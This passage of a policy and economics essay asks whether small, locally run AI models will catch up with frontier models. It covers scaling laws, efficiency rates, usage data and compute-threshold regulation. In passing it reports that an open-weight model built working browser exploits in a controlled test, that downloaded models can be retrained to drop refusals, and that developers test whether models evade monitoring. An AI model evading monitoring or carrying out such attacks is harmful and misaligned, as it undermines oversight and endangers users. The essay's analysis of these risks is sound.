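| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| GAIA, Qwen3-30B | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| GAIA, Qwen3-235B | – | 5.5% |

Running compressed copies of the models locally on the Mac did little harm to their success rates, which fell by about two points each time, within the margin of error. But the Mac took 10 to 11 times as long.

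The larger models in the table did no better on long tasks than the small ones, so the table doesn't prove that small models can't do such tasks. Kimi-K2.5 has a trillion parameters and scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b, while Qwen3-235B scored below Qwen3-30B. The programs that turned the models into agents may have held all of them back. The study didn't run any closed frontier model on these tasks, so it can't show how large the gap to those models was.

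Models that fit on a laptop have also become much better at this kind of work. DeepSeek's July update of V4 Flash gained 21 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though a compressed copy would lose some of that gain. On a fixed set of agent tasks, as on other benchmarks, small models seem to reach a given score some time after large ones, and by then frontier models will have moved on to longer tasks.

### Why the gap might close

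Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with little money will almost catch up with the richest ones. By a "meek" model they mean one with a small, fixed budget. They start from a scaling law that relates a model's loss to its training compute:

loss = 1070 × compute^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Better hardware makes each dollar buy 1.4 times as much computation every year, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The effective compute of a developer with a fixed budget therefore grows 3.92-fold a year. A frontier company benefits from the same improvements and also increases its spending 3.57-fold, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with compute C₀, the gap after t years is:

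loss gap = 1070 × [(3.92ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155)]

The paper's example is a $1,000 budget, enough for about 10²⁰ operations at the start. With that budget, the formula gives the following figures.

| Years | Frontier's compute advantage | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70-fold | 0.20 (largest) |
| 5 | 580-fold | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110-billion-fold | 0.01 |

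The gap grows at first because the frontier company pulls ahead quickly, then shrinks because each further multiplication of compute reduces loss by less than the one before. The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap peaks after nine or ten years.

While the gap in loss shrinks, the lag in time keeps growing. By the same formula, the meek developer needs almost two years to make the progress that the frontier company makes in one. After ten years, the meek developer's model is as good as the frontier model was after 5.2 years, so it is nearly five years behind. A small model could therefore be years behind and still be almost as good as the frontier model.

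This argument is about developers with little money, but local models don't usually come from them. Alibaba spent heavily on training Qwen3 8B, which is limited by the device's memory. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla has a separate term for model size, 406 ÷ parameters^0.34, which more training data cannot reduce. This term is 0.11 for a dense model with 30 billion parameters and 0.03 for one with a trillion. The 0.08 difference is about as large as the gap the $1,000 developer still has after ten years. It shrinks only if better methods get more out of each parameter, as they have for reasoning but hardly at all for facts.

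Gundlach and colleagues also model a user with a fixed budget for running models. The gap closes much faster in this case because, by their estimate, the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. In their model, a tenfold drop in cost lets the user run a model ten times as large, which corresponds to 100 times as much training compute, so the user can soon afford the frontier model. But part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper arithmetic, which doesn't help a laptop hold a larger model in memory.

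Their data from commercial models fits this distinction. Cheap hosted models were catching up with the best model, but it wasn't clear that small ones were. The gap on MMLU-Pro between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed quickly. When they grouped models by number of parameters instead, the data was inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

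Gundlach and colleagues assume that all models learn to predict the same body of human text, so that there is less and less left to learn. They are unsure whether the gap still closes when a rich developer uses reinforcement learning and synthetic data to teach a model skills that the text doesn't contain. This is a serious limitation of their argument, because much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning.

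### Accuracy on fixed tasks, or longer and longer tasks

Loss isn't what users care about, so Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three authors of the earlier paper, ask for which measures the gap closes. They take any measure of performance P that never falls as effective compute C rises. One developer's compute grows a-fold each year and the other's b-fold, with b greater than a and both greater than 1. The gap closes if

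P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t grows

This always happens if P has an upper limit, because both developers approach it. If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only if P(C) ÷ log log C goes to zero. (The proof also requires P to grow in a fairly regular way.)

The logarithm of each developer's compute follows a straight line, roughly t × log b for one and t × log a for the other. These lines move apart forever, but their ratio settles at log b ÷ log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, which is about 0.66 for growth rates of 14 and 3.92. On a measure that grows exactly like log log C, the gap therefore stays constant in the long run.

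Very few useful measures could grow more slowly than log log C. Squaring the compute C, say from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations, raises it by only 0.69. If a measure has no upper limit and visibly improves as companies spend more, the richer developer will almost certainly keep its lead.

Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers, one who checks a coding agent's work every few hours and one who wants to delegate the longest possible task. They include constants from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which can be used to put numbers on this example. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This length doubled about every seven months, and a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long. In the example, the meek developer keeps spending what GPT-4 cost in 2023 and advances at 55% of the frontier's pace.

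| Start of | Success on 4-hour tasks, frontier | Success on 4-hour tasks, fixed budget | Task length with 50% success, frontier | Task length with 50% success, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 67% | 26% | 9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 2028 | 85% | 38% | 30 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 2030 | 98% | 65% | 318 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 2035 | 99.99% | 97% | 121,000 hours | 217 hours |

For the engineer who checks every four hours, the frontier's lead peaks at about 47 percentage points in 2028 and drops to 3 by 2035. With the same two models, the engineer who wants to delegate as much as possible can give the frontier model tasks 8 times as long in 2027 and more than 500 times as long in 2035. The paper calls these estimates stylised, and nobody should take the last row literally, since 121,000 hours is about 60 years of full-time work.

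Even the engineer with the fixed tasks may not be satisfied with 97%. In the last row, the fixed-budget model fails more than 200 times as often as the frontier model. This three-point difference hardly matters if a failure means running the agent again, but the engineer will care about the failure rate itself if a failure means losing a customer's data. Fogelson and colleagues show that progress measured by the number of nines in a success rate (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) has no upper limit, so the richer developer keeps its lead. By the scaling law above, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Small models will therefore be good enough soonest where people can easily spot and correct mistakes.

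The result for measures with an upper limit may not hold for local models, because it assumes that the weaker developer's effective compute grows forever. A model that has to fit into a fixed amount of memory may stop improving before it reaches the top of the scale. On a test of obscure facts, for instance, a 30-billion-parameter model could always score below a trillion-parameter one, even though neither can score more than 100%.

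### What people choose

Goedecke expects users to choose the strongest model in their price range, which is a more careful claim than the one people sometimes make, that users always want the best model. Some of the best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Closed models handled about 70% of the tokens on average, and open-weight models reached about a third by the end of the period.

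Among open-weight models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share, while those with 15 to 70 billion and those with more than 70 billion gained. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that small models may no longer dominate open-weight use. But they point out that people are most likely to run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter doesn't record their use, so total use of small models may well have grown. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, also questions the finding, because models below 15 billion parameters are designed for efficiency.

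The middle size class includes gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3 and Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, which all fit on a good gaming GPU at 4 bits. The top class includes gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a 128 GB laptop. So if a small model is one that fits on a consumer device, some of the growth went to small models. The figures still suggest that people prefer larger models when somebody else provides the hardware. This is unsurprising, because hosted models of this size are so cheap that choosing a weaker one saves very little.

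Preferences also vary by task. Programming grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half, and for most of the period Anthropic's closed models received over 60% of the spending on programming. A programmer whose agent works alone for hours has good reason to pay for the strongest model. In roleplay, closed models' share of tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the end of the period. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the appeal of open models there partly to their looser content filters. Someone writing an interactive story may care more about what content a model allows than about how capable it is.

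In 2026, open-weight models overtook closed ones in requests on OpenRouter, which made it harder to argue that people always want the best model. Many users evidently accept a model that is a few months behind if it costs much less. But these models are hosted, and many of the strongest open ones are far too large for a laptop. A model that runs on a gaming GPU trails the frontier by ten months or more, and the shift doesn't show that the same users would accept that lag.

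Aubakirova and colleagues found that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than later users did. They think this happens when a model is the first to meet a particular need. If they are right, the first local model to do a job well enough on a user's own machine could keep that user even after stronger models appear.

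## Whether efficiency replaces scale or adds to it

Efficiency can replace scale only if it helps small models more than large ones, or if large models run out of room to improve.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how falling training costs affect rich and poor developers. Costs fall over time because hardware performs more arithmetic operations per dollar and algorithms need fewer operations to reach a given performance. Training a program to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

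Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of such progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the largest spenders reach levels nobody has reached before.

A simple example uses an invented formula:

score = 10 × log₁₀(spending in dollars × efficiency)

Efficiency starts at 1. A small developer spends $1 million and a large one $1 billion.

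| | Small developer | Large developer | Cost of scoring 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 90 | $1 billion |
| After a tenfold efficiency gain | 70 | 100 | $100 million |
| After a thousandfold gain | 90 | 120 | $1 million |
| The same, if the test stops at 100 | 90 | 100 | $1 million |

After the thousandfold gain, the small developer can do everything the large one could do at the start, but it is still 30 points behind. On a test with a maximum score of 100, the gap is down to 10 points, and the next tenfold gain closes it. Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling. The limit can be practical rather than technical. For example, an app that only has to recognise a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from a model that understands rarer words. Even at a ceiling, a leading company may keep its customers by building its model into products they already use,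 as Google did with its search engine and office software.

In reality, the large developer's budget also grows. If it had spent ten times as much by the third row, it would score 130 and lead by 40 points. Large companies also keep some of their improvements secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Releasing a model's weights narrows the gap, because it gives everybody the result of a training run that few could pay for.

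### Whether better algorithms favour large training runs

The example assumes that an improvement multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without well-known innovations and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and the saving seemed about the same at every scale they tried.

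The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed an eighth of the compute of its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target, and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient between 2017 and 2023. They attribute 88% of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data, both of which matter more in large training runs. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. However, their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their estimate for frontier models extrapolates far beyond what they tested.

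*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, uses this work to compare two scenarios. In the first, training runs grew as they actually did, and efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or about 3.5-fold a year. If every run had instead stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

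Mixture-of-experts models may be another case. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the design doubles efficiency at any scale, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Forethought also cites filtering the training data as a counterexample, because it helps small runs but can hurt very large ones.

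*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were working on large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find more methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already try to do. This is plausible, but it is a guess about future research.

A large training run can produce a small model. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B fits on a laptop, but by the usual formula its training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, over a million times the 10¹⁸ in Forethought's comparison. The evidence therefore shows that progress has favoured rich developers, who can use their compute to train small models too.

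Among efficiency methods, mixtures of experts and quantisation below 3 bits suit large models better, while compact caches and distillation do more for small ones. Together, these methods give no general reason to expect small models to catch up with large ones.

### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year differ by a factor of about thirty, mainly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers pretraining up to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single scale of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) measures how little compute later models needed to match an earlier model's score. The last column is calculated from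 the rates.

| Source | What became cheaper | Fall in compute per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Pretraining, with runs held at 10¹⁸ operations | 1.9-fold | 7.3 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Ability across many tests | about 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| MIRI | Matching an existing score, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

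MIRI's figures are probably so high partly because a developer catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, and the figures leave out the compute used to build the stronger model. Tuning models to the tests would also raise the figures. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was very uncertain, at about 20-fold with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

Still, followers could plausibly gain on the leaders. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, warns that better algorithms may cut the cost of existing abilities faster than they extend the frontier, which would make the access effect stronger than the performance effect. But followers couldn't overtake the leaders this way, because they would only be reproducing abilities the leaders already had.

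At the frontier, too, algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports some of the data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so the improvement came from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

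This is good evidence that a better model doesn't always need a bigger training run, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needs less compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the company's spending fits that view. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

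Very little of the quarter's spending goes to any one model's final training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million GPU-hours on H100s working at half their rated speed. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, it costs $112 million, or roughly 1% of the quarter's spending. The rest presumably goes mostly to serving customers, running experiments and training other models.

Experiments are how a company finds better algorithms in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

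(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labour and ten times the compute, a company would make progress 2.8 times as fast. This figure depends on assumed exponents, but more compute does seem to speed up progress, since researchers need it to test which of their ideas work. Efficiency gains at the frontier therefore depend partly on scale.

### The Jevons effect

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. They made steam power cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that the added demand outweighed the coal saved.

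Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call its elasticity. An elasticity of 1.5 means that a 1% fall in price raises demand by about 1.5%. If prices fall in line with efficiency and the elasticity is constant, then

change in total compute used = (efficiency gain)^(elasticity − 1)

Suppose that producing a token takes a tenth as much compute and that its price falls by the same proportion. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, people use 32 times as many tokens and total compute rises 3.2-fold. If it is 0.5, they use 3.2 times as many and total compute falls by about two thirds.

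DeepSeek's models set off a public argument in early 2025 about whether efficiency would reduce the need for scale. The company put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run at about $5.6 million and released its reasoning model R1 in January. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors worried that efficient models would need fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox and predicted that AI use would soar as models became more efficient. Over the following year the large cloud companies spent more on data centres than ever.

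That fits the Jevons effect but doesn't prove it. Microsoft and Meta had announced large budgets for 2025 before the shares fell, so they weren't reacting to the fall. Models also became much more capable during the year, which would have raised demand even at constant prices.

Later figures also show efficiency and scale growing together. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 must come from improvements that arithmetic capacity doesn't measure, such as faster memory and better software. Companies bought far more chips instead of using that gain to buy fewer, and there was still a shortage.

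Cheaper tokens should raise total use most for agents, because people can hand over jobs that weren't worth paying for before. The effect should be weak where people already have all they want. Someone who asks for twenty short answers a day won't ask for two hundred when each costs a tenth as much, because reading them takes time. Cheaper tokens also can't raise total use while something else limits it, such as electricity or a legal cap on compute.

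As with any other efficiency gain, growing demand could use up the computation saved by moving easy queries to people's devices. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' simulation, perfect routing cut computation by 77%. The remaining demand would have to grow at least 4.4-fold to fill the data centres again. That would take about eight months if demand grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, or 16 months if it grew threefold a year. Local models could therefore become very popular without making data centres smaller for long.

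### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's threshold.

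Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and roughly 32 trillion training tokens, comes to 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations before post-training, just under the EU's threshold. Models for personal devices are further below it. Qwen3 8B, for example, reached about a sixth of the threshold. Distillation makes training compute still less informative, because a student model can be trained with a tiny fraction of the compute used for its teacher.

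Efficiency gains also make a fixed limit on training compute less effective over time. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the cap would keep it out of reach for 7.3 years at the slowest rate in the table above and for little more than a year at the fastest.

Which rate applies depends on which companies the cap covers. If some companies keep training far larger models, others can learn from those models, and it is safer to assume something like MIRI's rate. If the cap binds everyone, nobody can train stronger models for others to learn from, and methods that help only in large runs would be of little use. Forethought argues that a hard cap would then be more effective than people had thought, and that there would be less need to restrict research on algorithms. By the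 same reasoning, holding back algorithms while letting training runs grow would be hard, because larger runs make good methods easier to notice.

Kaplan's disclosure worried some supporters of such agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) calls it bad news for plans that rely on inspectors watching every large cluster, since smaller, unwatched clusters may soon be enough. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, and that the strongest may have used more computation. He guesses that a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would still need about 10²⁶ with the newest methods. If so, the plans have a smaller safety margin, but a laboratory with a few hundred GPUs still couldn't build a frontier model.

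Regulators could measure something else. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic wants to combine tests of what a finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring with a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting all the compute that a company uses to make models more capable, including experiments. Final training runs are a small part of that total, so this limit would be much harder to avoid by training more efficiently. But it would work only for companies big enough to inspect, and it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

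### Safeguards and the number of people a rule must reach

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts, and fix weaknesses in its safeguards for every user at once. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't do any of this or take the model back. Users can also retrain a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

These problems come from open weights rather than small size. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can still check who its customers are, and Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring such checks. Apple and Google put closed models on people's devices and can keep updating them. The hardest case for oversight is an open-weight model on the user's machine, where no company sees the requests.

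Such models can already do harm. In November, Epoch AI reported a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attacked six versions of the Firefox browser. The model identified flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users, then built working attacks for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Models that fit on a gaming GPU are further behind the frontier, so defenders have somewhat more time before an attacker can do this at home.

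A personal device also limits how much harm one person can do. A GB200 rack can generate as many tokens per second as roughly 7,000 DGX Sparks while running a much larger model. Anyone who wanted to run thousands of agents at once would still need a data centre, where a provider could notice and stop them. Oversight of data centres therefore remains useful against large operations, even if it misses small ones.

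The number of developers that a rule must cover also grows. At the same assumed cost as before, training a model like Qwen3 8B takes about $1.9 million of GPU time, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. A year later, at Ho and colleagues' rate, it would take about $320,000. Fogelson and colleagues write that if such models reach frontier abilities, governments may have to secure the cooperation of many actors or enforce rules through the chips themselves. Enforcement through chips would need new technology and considerable political will.

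### Weaker oversight or less concentrated power

Pilz and colleagues think that dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the models of the largest spenders and then spread. In the time between, they want large developers to test their models for these abilities and report the results to governments, which would prepare defences. A lead also lets the largest companies find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. These measures, and a joint pause in development, become harder as more people get the same abilities. In biology, defence may not work at all, because even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with the help of a somewhat weaker one.

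Oversight is easiest when a few companies control the technology, but that control gives those companies, and the governments that supervise them, a great deal of power. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States. A model on a person's own computer keeps working whatever an American company or official decides. Outside researchers can also examine released weights for flaws that a developer missed or did not disclose. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small groups to find uses that companies would never pursue.

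Diffusion does less to limit concentration where an ability can keep improving without limit, or where success depends on having a better model than the other side, as in trading, law or war. Cheap local models would do little to reduce the leaders' power in those areas, though they would make people less dependent on the leaders for everyday work.

Misuse often works differently, because a model can be good enough to attack an unpatched browser without being the best available. The spread of capable models may therefore weaken oversight of such attacks sooner than it weakens the largest companies. This is a stronger argument for care in releasing the weights of models with new and dangerous abilities than for keeping people from running ordinary models at home. For Firefox, the most useful defence would be to get patches to users faster, which would also help against attackers who use closed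 models.
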